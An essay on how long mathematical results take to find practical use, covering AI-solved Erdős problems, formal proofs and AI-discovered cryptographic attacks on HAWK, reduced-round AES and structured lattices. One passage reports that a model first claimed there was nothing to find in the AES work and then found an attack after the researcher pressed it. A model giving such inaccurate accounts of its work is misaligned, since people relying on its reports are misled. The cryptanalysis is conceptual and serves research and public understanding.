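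A better method is to start from all published papers and see which ones become useful. Ahmadpour and Jones (2017) did this in *The dual frontier*, using 32 million research articles and 4.8 million US patents. They measured a paper's distance from patents as the fewest citations connecting it to one, so a paper that a patent cites directly is at distance 1. Among papers cited at least once, 80% were connected to a later patent by a chain of citations, and 61% of patents were connected back to a paper. The typical distance for these linked papers and patents was two to four citations. Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents, while computer science was close to them.

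This supports the idea that mathematics usually reaches technology through other subjects, but a chain of several citations is weak evidence that the first paper was necessary for the invention. The 80% figure also excludes papers that nobody cited. On the other hand, citations probably understate the use of mathematics, because engineers learn it from textbooks and software and have no reason to cite Boole, for example, in a patent on a computer chip.

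Economists have measured the delay for science in general, though not for mathematics alone. *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (Adams, 1990) tested how well measures of accumulated academic knowledge explained productivity in US manufacturing industries from 1949 to 1983. Academic research took roughly 20 years after it appeared to affect an industry's productivity. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology (fields such as engineering) and about 30 for science that reached an industry through other industries. If mathematics mostly takes the indirect route, as the patent data suggest, 30 years may be the most relevant figure.

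The 20-year average could change, because part of it reflects choices about money. Adams points out that a rise in real interest rates should reduce basic research relative to development. Discounted at 5% a year, a dollar that arrives in 20 years is worth about 38 cents today, and one that arrives in 30 years is worth about 23 cents, so firms have good reason to put off work with such distant returns.

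The time scientists take to read new work explains only a small part of the delay. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used citations between scientific papers to trace ideas through the US economy. The most common lag averaged three years, both between universities and between firms and universities. Adams and Clemmons (2013), in a later paper with the same title, put the average lag at six years, longer for more complex papers and shorter for larger teams. They found no sign that anyone delayed strategically. These studies measure something different from the productivity study, so their lags can't simply be subtracted from its 20 years. Still, scientists in firms seem to hear about new work many years before it changes what factories produce.

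*Academic Science, Industrial R&D, and the Growth of Inputs* (Adams and Sveikauskas, 1993) models how new science affects industrial research. A firm runs several research projects, each with some chance of beating the best existing technology, and new science raises that chance. If ten independent projects each have a 5% chance, the probability that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If science raises each project's chance to 10%, that probability drops to about 0.35. (These percentages are illustrative.) Without new science, the search eventually stops producing improvements, because every success makes the existing technology harder to beat. The paper's data on US manufacturing supported the model's prediction that science affects industrial research first and output later. In this model, a theorem improves the odds of success, but a firm still has to hire people and run the projects.

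### Why it takes so long, and what a fast machine could change

Sometimes a theorem goes unused because nobody yet has a problem that needs it. This was the main reason Euler's theorem took 214 years to be used in public-key encryption, and a machine that had proved it in 1663 would only have made the lag longer. A fast prover can't create a need for public-key encryption before there are networks. However, it could search existing theorems as soon as a need appears, and their number is now growing very quickly.

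A lack of accurate data delayed the use of conic sections in astronomy. Johannes Kepler had Tycho Brahe's observations, which were much more accurate than earlier ones. His best model of Mars with a circular orbit differed from some of them by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the moon's apparent width. With older observations, he could have attributed that difference to measurement error. Even a prover with every theorem about ellipses would have had no good reason to prefer an elliptical orbit for Mars until somebody made better measurements.

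Gallager's codes show how a lack of hardware can delay the use of mathematics. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that people could send messages over a noisy line with almost no errors, up to a certain rate, but his proof gave no practical code. In the early 1960s Robert Gallager, an engineer at MIT, found codes that come close to Shannon's limit. The sender adds extra digits that must satisfy many small checks, and the receiver repeatedly updates its estimate of each digit until all the checks are satisfied. This decoding took too much computing at the time, and most researchers forgot about the codes. David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered them in the mid-1990s, when computers could handle the decoding.

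Shor's algorithm has a similar problem. It would factor large numbers quickly, and so break RSA, but only on a quantum computer far larger than any yet built. Better mathematics can reduce the size of the machine required, but somebody still has to build it.

In other cases the problem and the mathematics both exist, but no one knows about both. George Boole treated logic as algebra, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Shannon learned this algebra in a philosophy course and then worked with electrical relays at MIT. He saw that two switches in a row conduct only if both are closed, which is Boole's "and", while two side by side conduct if either is closed, which is "or". An engineer can therefore simplify a circuit on paper, for example by using the rule AB + AC = A(B + C) to replace four switches with three.

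Johann Radon's 1917 theorem shows how to reconstruct the inside of an object from totals measured along lines through it, which is what a CT scanner has to do with X-rays. The physicist Allan Cormack worked out his own solution in the early 1960s and learned of Radon's only years later, and the engineer Godfrey Hounsfield built the first scanner with a different method. Radon's theorem went unused in medicine for 54 years, but doctors who read it in 1917 would still have lacked the computers needed for a scanner.

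There is statistical evidence for this barrier. Adams (2005), in *The Contribution of Science and Technology to Production*, summarises work in which a scientific paper was 10 to 100 times more likely to cite a given paper from its own field than one from another field. Links between different fields were statistically significant in fewer than a quarter of the possible cases. Some of this separation is harmless, because most chemistry papers are irrelevant to an economist. But researchers can also miss useful connections, and finding these is a machine's best chance of shortening the lag. A model trained on both number theory and radio engineering doesn't have to come across one by chance while working on the other. It may still not notice a connection between them without a prompt, as the mathematician who described the discovery of compressed sensing for CNA pointed out.

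The last delay is adoption. The key papers on compressed sensing appeared in 2006, and researchers tried the method on MRI scanners within about a year, but US regulators didn't clear the first commercial products until 2017. An AI system could have written the software faster and perhaps designed better trials, but hospitals would still have needed evidence from patients and money for new equipment. Adoption is much quicker when the people who have the mathematics can use it themselves. Codebreakers, for example, don't need a regulator's approval. In the autumn of 2026, researchers described attacks that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, within weeks of the refutation's release.

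### Mathematics made to order

Someone who commissions a piece of mathematics already has a problem to solve, usually has the data and equipment needed to use the answer, and often has the authority to act on it. Most of the causes of delay are then absent from the start, so the lag should be short. If this is right, the centuries between Apollonius and Kepler are a poor guide to what a government or company could do by putting its own questions to a superhuman prover.

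Abraham Wald's work is the clearest example of mathematics becoming useful quickly. In early 1943 a US Navy officer complained that ammunition tests used up a fixed number of rounds even when the result was obvious early on. Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked out when an inspector could safely stop. Suppose a good batch has 1% defective items and a bad one has 10%. The inspector keeps a running ratio, starting at 1, that shows how much better the results fit a bad batch than a good one. Each defective item multiplies the ratio by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and each sound item multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. To keep both kinds of error to about 5%, the inspector rejects the batch if the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19. The inspector can therefore accept the batch if the first 31 items are all sound, or reject it as soon as a second defective item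 turns up among the first 19. Such tests need about half as many items on average as fixed-size tests with the same error rates, and US inspectors were using them before the war ended.

George Dantzig also developed the simplex method for a customer, the US Air Force, which had to divide limited supplies among many activities. If the goal and the limits are all linear, the possible plans form a many-sided solid, and if there is a best plan, at least one lies at a corner. The method starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring one until there is none. In a 1947 trial, clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to find the cheapest diet from 77 foods that met nine nutritional requirements. Oil companies soon applied the method to fuel.

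Rudolf Kalman developed his filter for a problem engineers already had, estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, though he did not develop it for Apollo. The filter combines a prediction with a new measurement, giving more weight to the more reliable one. If a spacecraft's predicted distance is 100 kilometres with a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 4, and an instrument reads 105 with a variance of 1, the filter moves the estimate four-fifths of the way to the reading, to 104. It needs only the latest estimate, not the whole history of measurements, so it suited a small onboard computer. Stanley Schmidt at NASA was looking for a way to navigate to the moon when Kalman visited in 1960, and he saw that the filter would work.

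The table fits the argument fairly well. Of the five cases done at least partly to order, four had lags of 11 years or less. Among the cases not done to order, the shortest completed lag is 54 years. Gallager's codes are the exception, and show that working to order doesn't help much if the hardware is missing. Leonid Kantorovich's work, which is not in the table, is another exception. He developed a form of linear programming in 1939 after a Soviet plywood enterprise asked him how to share work among its machines. Soviet planners, who could have gained most from his methods, were slow to accept them and made little use of them for roughly two decades.

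However, the comparison isn't a fair test, because the two groups come from different periods. The cases of mathematics done to order all date from 1943 or later, when governments and companies had large research organisations and, before long, computers. The completed cases without an order all began before 1920. The table cannot yet include an unordered theorem from 1980 that will find a use in 2060. Separating the effect of an order from the effect of the period would require comparing ordered and unordered mathematics from the same decade, including the failures.

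Lags measured from a result to its first use also leave out mathematics that people wanted but never got. Mathematicians have had a strong reason since 1977 to look for a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers, but nearly half a century later they have published nothing fast enough to break RSA at the key sizes in use. A superhuman prover might shorten the wait between a question and its theorem, at least when the question has a useful answer. The people who asked for Wald's result could have used it almost at once if it had come sooner, whereas Gallager's would still have had to wait for faster computers.

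## What came of the open problems that AI systems solved in 2025

The AI results of late 2025 are about a year old, so we can now look at what, if anything, people have done with them. Nobody picked these results for having become useful, so following them forward avoids part of the bias in famous examples. Most of the record consists of solutions to problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, a study that used a Google program on 67 problems, a formal proof of a known theorem about prime numbers, and a collection of case studies from OpenAI.

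### The Erdős problems

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed problems wherever he went and often offered a small cash prize for the solution. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started a website to track them. It lists 1,217 problems, of which 652 are unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. The problems range from central questions in number theory or combinatorics to minor curiosities.

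In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11, as Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts. Sellke described the problems as "listed as open", but Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post.

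Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. This is right about the lack of novelty, but it understates how hard the answers were to find. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes the search. The paper that settled Erdős problem 515 proved a more general result in different vocabulary, and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question. The answer to problem 1043 was a brief aside between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. For part of problem 750, GPT-5 found a theorem about a slightly different question and supplied the missing step itself. The theorem gives a large set of points that splits into two parts, with no connections inside either part. Erdős had asked for a large set with no connections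 at all, so the larger part answers his question.

Searches like these can shorten the delay caused by not knowing which mathematics already exists, but Sawhney still had to suspect that an answer existed and ask for it.

New solutions came a little later. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college without a degree, spent December running batches of Erdős problems through GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, and within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. By January 4, 2026, the pair had a solution to problem 728, about when certain whole numbers divide others. Aristotle, a prover from the startup Harmonic, produced a Lean version of the proof two days later. A forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found none, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem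 #728* (2026).

Tao judged that AI had solved problem 728 "more or less autonomously", but noted that people had already proved similar results by similar methods. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) counts it among the minor problems that can be solved with known techniques. Another problem from the same month, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

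Citation counts don't help much in judging what came of these solutions. Scientific American reports that solutions to the more obscure Erdős problems are rarely worth submitting to a journal and that later papers rarely cite them. This was true before AI began to produce them. The usual citation lag of about three years also hasn't passed yet.

### Better constructions for 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 solved and unsolved problems, most of which involve finding an object that is as large, small or efficient as possible. AlphaEvolve is a Google program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites computer code. Each piece of code constructs or searches for an object, another program scores the result, and the model then revises the highest-scoring versions. Setting up a problem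 typically took up to a few hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases, improved it in several, and did worse in others.

One improvement concerns Kakeya sets in a finite grid. Each point has three coordinates from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and arithmetic wraps around at p like the hours on a clock. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how few points it can have. For primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found sets with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 13, that is at most 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. A second AI system proved the formula, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. But earlier constructions already had the same p³ and p² terms, so the improvement affects only the smaller terms, which become a negligible share of the total as p grows.

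Two of the 67 problems led to further papers by Terence Tao, one of the study's authors. In one case, AlphaEvolve produced a set built from complicated surfaces, and the researchers got a better result by replacing the surfaces with simpler ones and adding a probabilistic argument. The study concludes that AlphaEvolve does well when an answer is within reach of current mathematics but nobody has had time to find it, and that it is probably unsuitable for problems that need deep new insights.

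Hints made a large difference. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve at first missed the best known construction, but soon got close and eventually matched it after the researchers told it that a set of that size was possible. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was open, so they let it treat the problem as easier. A company with an unsolved technical problem could likewise tell an AI system that the problem is solvable or easy, but it wouldn't know whether that was true.

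### A formal proof and a set of case studies

The prime number theorem estimates how many primes there are up to a given number, and the strong version also limits how far off the estimate can be. Below a million, for instance, the most common accurate estimate gives about 78,628 primes, and the actual count is 78,498. Mathematicians had proved both versions by 1899, so the task in 2025 was to write a proof of the strong one in Lean. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), a human-led project on the theorem had relied on software engineers who volunteered a few hours at weekends, and on a five-day workshop where people worked eight hours a day.

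In September 2025, Math, Inc. released a Lean proof of the strong version, about 25,000 lines long. Its AI agent Gauss wrote most of it, with human help on strategy and key lemmas. The company says this took weeks rather than months or years. Gauss then moved on to the densest ways of packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) reports that people had expected the 8-dimensional case to need six more months, and that Gauss finished the 24-dimensional case in two weeks. The sphere-packing code came to roughly 200,000 lines.

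The OpenAI case studies by Bubeck and colleagues contain four new mathematical results, which the researchers call modest in scope. Much of the rest is rediscovery. One example is about gradient descent, a standard method for finding a function's minimum by repeatedly stepping downhill. The question was how large the steps can be while guaranteeing that no step lowers the function more than the one before it. A recent paper had proved this guarantee for steps up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the slope can change, and shown that it can fail above 1.75/L. GPT-5 Pro extended the guarantee to 1.5/L in under 18 minutes, but humans had already extended it to 1.75/L in a revised version of the paper, which the model didn't consult.

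In another case, two computer scientists used GPT-5 to get an elegant proof that answered a question they had wondered about for years. They later learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, estimated that GPT-5 had saved him one to three hours on a step in his own research, but wrote that no model had yet made a decisive contribution to his work.

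In the collection, an immunologist also reports that GPT-5 Pro explained an old experiment and correctly predicted an unpublished result. This is evidence that a general model can help in a laboratory, but not that any of the new theorems helped there.

"None found" in the table means the papers and news accounts about the work mention no such case. A full search of later citations and patents might find one.

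| Work | Result | Difficulty, according to specialists | Who built on it | Use outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős literature search (October 2025) | Published solutions to 10 problems listed as open | Hard to find; nothing new to prove | Later AI searches of Bloom's list | None found |
| Erdős problem 728 (January 2026) | New solution, with Lean proof | Minor; known methods | None found | None found |
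| 67-problem study (November 2025) | Several improved constructions | Within reach of current mathematics | Two papers by Tao | None found |
| Strong prime number theorem (September 2025) | Lean proof of a known theorem | Laborious rather than deep | Math, Inc. reused the agent; reuse of the proof: none found | None found |
| OpenAI case studies (November 2025) | Four new mathematical results | Modest in scope | None found | None found for the four results |

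AlphaEvolve has also saved computing power in Google's data centres, but through work separate from these 67 problems. The problems have some use within AI research, since *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, cites the study's repository.

### How mathematicians' work changed

The methods of 2025 had more consequences than the theorems. Tao started a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which stopped at the end of June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counted its entries. AI had helped with literature searches on 77 problems and with formal proofs on 184. It had worked with people on 116 problems, and largely alone on 57 for which nobody had identified comparable earlier work. The categories overlap and include partial and incorrect solutions, so none of these figures is a count of problems solved. Still, AI's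 role in finding and checking mathematics is at least as prominent in the record as its role in inventing it.

Literature search has become routine enough that failed searches are useful too. Bloom, Tao and others began to post when a model's search had found no solution, which gives some assurance that a problem really is open.

The growth in formal proofs is easy to measure in lines of code, but a line count doesn't show whether anyone can reuse the proofs. In Poiroux's (2025) *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, one Lean user said of the prime number proof, "Those are some monster proof bodies." A long proof written by an agent can establish a theorem and still be awkward to maintain or reuse.

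Refutations have come faster, mostly in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom and three colleagues later used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. None of the 2025 results is known to have led to such important work so quickly. Gowers, who six months earlier had seen no decisive contribution from AI, said he would have recommended the unit-distance paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

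Checking proofs has become more work. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human has read". Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers of the First Proof test, said that a model will offer a confident solution about 90% of the time. Her colleagues had to check every submission, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto found that most of those he glanced at were bogus. Formal proofs reduce this work, but someone still has to check whether the result is new.

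Mathematicians have also changed what they work on. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more because he sees no point now that AI can do it. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and does mathematics in his spare time, instead uses AI. He credits it with most of the ideas in his recent papers, simplifies and generalises its proofs, and has more human collaborators than before. Attention to open problems is uneven. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), 14 of a sample of 50 AI-assisted claims about open conjectures concern Erdős problems, which are easy to find on one website and often easy to state.

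### What one quiet year can show

Practical uses typically take 20 or 30 years to appear, so the empty column in the table is what one would expect even if a fair number of these results were going to matter. Suppose that ten of the new results will each find a use eventually, after an average wait of 20 years, with the same chance in every year. The probability that none has found one after a year is about 0.61, or about 0.72 if the average wait is 30 years. The figure of ten is invented, and real uses probably come more slowly at first.

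It does count against the stronger claim that solving open problems by machine brings practical gains almost at once, but only weakly, because people chose problems that were open, clearly stated and easy to check. Nobody was waiting for the answers, unlike with Wald's wartime tests. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that most Erdős problems stand alone and their solutions need not have any broader implications.

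The solved problems were also a small and favourable selection. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported settling 13 of 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. Eight or nine of the 13, depending on the account, already had solutions in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) later tested stronger models on problems chosen in advance for difficulty and interest. With a budget of $300 per problem, an early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68, and four other models solved none. If Astra used its whole budget each time, that is about $10,000 per solution. This would be cheap for an answer that somebody needed, but a customer with one particular question would have had a poor chance of getting it answered.

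A better test would be to follow questions that engineers, banks or intelligence agencies asked AI systems in 2025, but many of those customers would have had good reason to keep the answers secret.

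## What mathematics can do to encryption

If mathematics alone can give anyone power over others, codebreaking is the most likely way. Intelligence agencies already store encrypted messages and own large computers, so they could use new mathematics faster than almost anyone else.

A cipher scrambles a message so that only people with the right key can read it. In a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver share one secret key. The most widely used is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. To agree on such a key, strangers on the internet need public-key methods such as RSA, which is built on Euler's theorem. Public-key methods also provide digital signatures, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine and phones use to check that an update comes from the manufacturer.

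All of these methods rest on hardness assumptions, unproved beliefs that a problem has no fast algorithm. For RSA, the problem is factoring large numbers. The main evidence for such an assumption is that many able people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. Their failure is weaker evidence about what a much better mathematician would find.

### Asymptotic and concrete security

A claim that someone has "broken" a cipher can refer to its asymptotic security or its concrete security. Asymptotic security describes how the computation needed for an attack grows as keys get longer without limit. Concrete security is the number of operations needed to break the cipher at the key size in use. Cryptographers usually give it as a power of two, so 112-bit strength means an attack takes about 2¹¹² operations.

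An algorithm is polynomial-time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Suppose a machine finds a way to factor an n-bit number in n¹⁰ steps. RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, uses 2,048-bit numbers, and 2,048 is 2¹¹, so the attack would take (2¹¹)¹⁰ = 2¹¹⁰ steps. That is close to the 112-bit strength, or about 2¹¹² steps, that US standards already assign to RSA-2048. A billion computers that each did a billion steps a second would need about 41 million years. If the method took n³ steps instead, the attack would take 2³³ steps, and one such computer would finish in about nine seconds.

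Both methods factor in polynomial time, so knowing that a method is polynomial isn't enough to know whether it would break RSA in practice. Constant factors matter too. If the n³ method had a constant factor of 2⁸⁰, the total would be back at 2¹¹³. An attack can also be practical without being polynomial. A method that halved the exponent, from 2¹¹² to 2⁵⁶, would let a thousand of those computers break a key in under a day.

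Even the impractical n¹⁰ method would worry cryptographers, because longer keys would no longer help much. Doubling the key length to 4,096 bits would make the attack take only about a thousand times more computation.

### A signature scheme and a weakened cipher

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One targets HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and the other targets a weakened version of AES. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), each cost roughly $100,000 in computing at the company's customer prices, and neither affects any system in use.

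HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, the public key describes a simple grid in disguise, and the private key is the information needed to undo the disguise.

The attack uses a symmetry of the lattice, which is a movement that puts the whole grid of points back onto itself, as a quarter turn does to a square grid. Every lattice has a symmetry that sends each point to its opposite, but that one doesn't help an attacker. Earlier researchers had proved that a less obvious symmetry would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they didn't know whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. The model found such a symmetry and used it to speed up the search for the key.

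For HAWK-256, the smallest key size, the expected number of operations needed to recover the private key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion operations a second, the attack would take under five minutes instead of about 585 years. The larger sizes remain impractical to attack. The number of operations still grows exponentially with key size, but the designers would have to double the key size to restore the strength they had claimed, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

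The work took about 60 hours. Several copies of the model shared ideas, and one copy rejected the main idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organisation. The result is easy to trust because the attack runs from start to finish and anyone can test whether it recovers a key.

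AES encrypts by repeating a scrambling step called a round. With a 128-bit key, it uses 10 rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. The best earlier attacks of this type on 7 rounds store a huge table of intermediate results and look for matches. At one stage, the attacker has to look up each of 256 possible values of an unknown quantity. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same whatever that value is, so one lookup replaces 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but after further optimisation the whole attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one.

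The attack is still infeasible in practice because the attacker must get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than 10¹⁵ years at a billion messages a second. It also applies only to a version of the cipher with three fewer rounds than the full one.

In the AES run, the model at first reported that there was nothing to find, much as GPT-5.2 had made little progress on Erdős problems that it was told were open. In later prompts, the researcher contributed no cryptography and only insisted that the model keep to the original target and produce a substantial result. The model then found the idea within days. Two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), considers the HAWK and AES results very different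 in quality.

Less famous ciphers may be easier targets. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic reports an attack on 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The attack does not affect the full cipher, and in July the company was still working out its exact limits.

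### The lattice papers of November 30

ML-KEM matters far more than HAWK because people already use it. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that ML-KEM is a NIST standard for agreeing on keys, and that it protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages in Signal and iMessage. A related standard, ML-DSA, provides signatures. Both belong to lattice cryptography, a family of methods that cryptographers expect to resist attacks by quantum computers.

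The underlying problem, learning with errors, can be illustrated with two secret numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, and arithmetic in which only remainders on division by 17 count. Then 2x + 7y is 7 and 4x + 9y is 6, and anyone who sees these two equations can find x and y with school algebra. But suppose a small error is added to each value before it is published, so that 7 becomes 8 and 6 becomes 5. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second now gives 5y = 11, so y = 9, which is wrong because the algebra has amplified the errors. With hundreds of unknowns, elimination amplifies the errors so much that it can't recover the answer.

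A system with independent random coefficients corresponds to an unstructured lattice. Encryption based on such a system is slow and needs large keys, so ML-KEM uses coefficients with a pattern, which correspond to a structured lattice. Within a block, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with a change of sign for the number that wraps around. For example, (a, b, c, d) is followed by (−d, a, b, c). The 256 numbers in the first row therefore determine all 65,536 coefficients in a 256-by-256 block. The best practical attacks have mostly not used this pattern.

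On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices by an unreleased Claude model. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* notes that the release includes Lean versions of the main claims. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the most careful outside account of the resources the attack would need. Several of the group's 21 members had received drafts two weeks earlier.

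The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. If n is the size of each block and the number of blocks stays fixed, it takes n^(c log₂ n) steps for some constant c. The standards use n = 256, and log₂ 256 is 8, so with c = 1 the algorithm would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, which would be a disaster for ML-KEM. But the asymptotic result doesn't fix c, and with c = 16 the algorithm would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, far too many to run.

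The table compares that version with an exponential attack that takes 2^(n/2) steps. Both formulas are invented for illustration, but they show how a method can be a great theoretical advance and still be useless at the sizes people use.

| Block size n | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

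The crossover size in this example lies between 4,096 and 8,192, and by then both attacks are far beyond any conceivable computer.

The review group estimates that, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, the real attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as the number of quantum bits in the machine, but the group's figure is for operations.

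ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security levels in a way that doesn't suit the attack. They use more blocks and keep n at 256, but the algorithm's advantage appears as n grows, and extra blocks increase the exponent in its running time. This is one reason to choose the highest security level an application can support, as the group advises.

Still, the result is bad news for structured lattices in the long run. Anthropic called it "a limited signal" that someone might find weaknesses in them later, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). There were earlier signals too. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein pointed out on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that a famous early system for computing on encrypted data is open to a polynomial-time quantum attack when built with the same pattern as ML-KEM. Ogilvie (2026), in *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE*, found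 that symmetries in structured lattices make some attacks stronger at realistic sizes, although the usual estimates treat the structure as harmless. Symmetry also weakened HAWK. It seems reasonable to expect more attacks of this kind, and the review group expects the new one to improve. Nobody knows whether the improvements will make the actual standards easier to break.

The release made unstructured lattices look more secure. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Its other three papers concern the theory, including results that show how solving one lattice problem would help solve another. Such results can support a cipher by showing that breaking it would also solve a second problem that experts believe is hard. The review group regards these findings as meaningful evidence for the security of the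 mainstream unstructured systems.

That evidence is not proof, and researchers outside the laboratories are studying the same problems. The main result of *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) came from a conversation with a publicly available OpenAI model. The algorithm solves a problem closely related to learning with errors, but it needs a quasi-polynomial number of specially prepared quantum states, and the known conversion from learning with errors supplies only a polynomial number. Closing that gap would threaten encryption based on unstructured lattices as well. *Beyond LWE* (2026) examines which assumptions would still hold if the dihedral coset problem were solved.

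Attacks that run on ordinary computers have also improved slightly. The review group mentions attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but says they are only slightly faster than exponential. Gao, Han and Hu (2026), in *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, reached a similar result by a different method, with help from OpenAI models. Their method covers families related to both structured and unstructured schemes. For ML-KEM's family, it divides the exponent by about twice ln ln n, where n is now the total number of secret coefficients. The value of ln ln n grows very slowly, from about 1.8 when n is 512, as in the smallest version of ML-KEM, to only 2.6 when n is a million. Gao and colleagues don't claim any loss of concrete security for the versions in use.

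### The falling cost of a quantum attack on RSA

For RSA, by contrast, a polynomial-time quantum attack has been known in theory since Shor's algorithm appeared in 1994. Recent work therefore brings no asymptotic surprise, but it reduces the computing resources the attack would need.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used language models to search for a quantum circuit that needs fewer resources. They count Toffoli gates, basic operations that flip one bit if two others are both 1, and logical qubits, each of which engineers would have to build from many unreliable physical qubits. Their circuit does its arithmetic with about 20,000 small primes instead of one very large number. An earlier design, from 2025, needed a separate table lookup for each prime. The new one shares each lookup among up to 24 primes, which gives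 the largest reduction in gates. It needs about 0.98 billion Toffoli gates and 2,433 logical qubits, compared with 4.7 billion gates and 1,691 qubits for a good version of the earlier design.

*Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) found a similar saving in the same month, with 46% fewer gates than the 2025 design at 1,806 qubits. Neither paper changes how the required computation grows with key length. But a billion gates is about 2³⁰, while the lattice attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. For anyone choosing between RSA and ML-KEM today, these counts are more useful than the names of the two growth rates.

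The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen from 20 million to under a million with the 2025 design. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that about 23,000 superconducting qubits of a special kind could do it in 3.14 days. It generously assumes that these qubits never suffer one of the two main kinds of error, and nobody has built such a machine. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, now expects quantum computers to break current encryption well before the usual estimates of 2035 or later. This is partly because of better hardware and partly because of mathematical advances in algorithms and error-correcting codes.

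### What a real break would be worth

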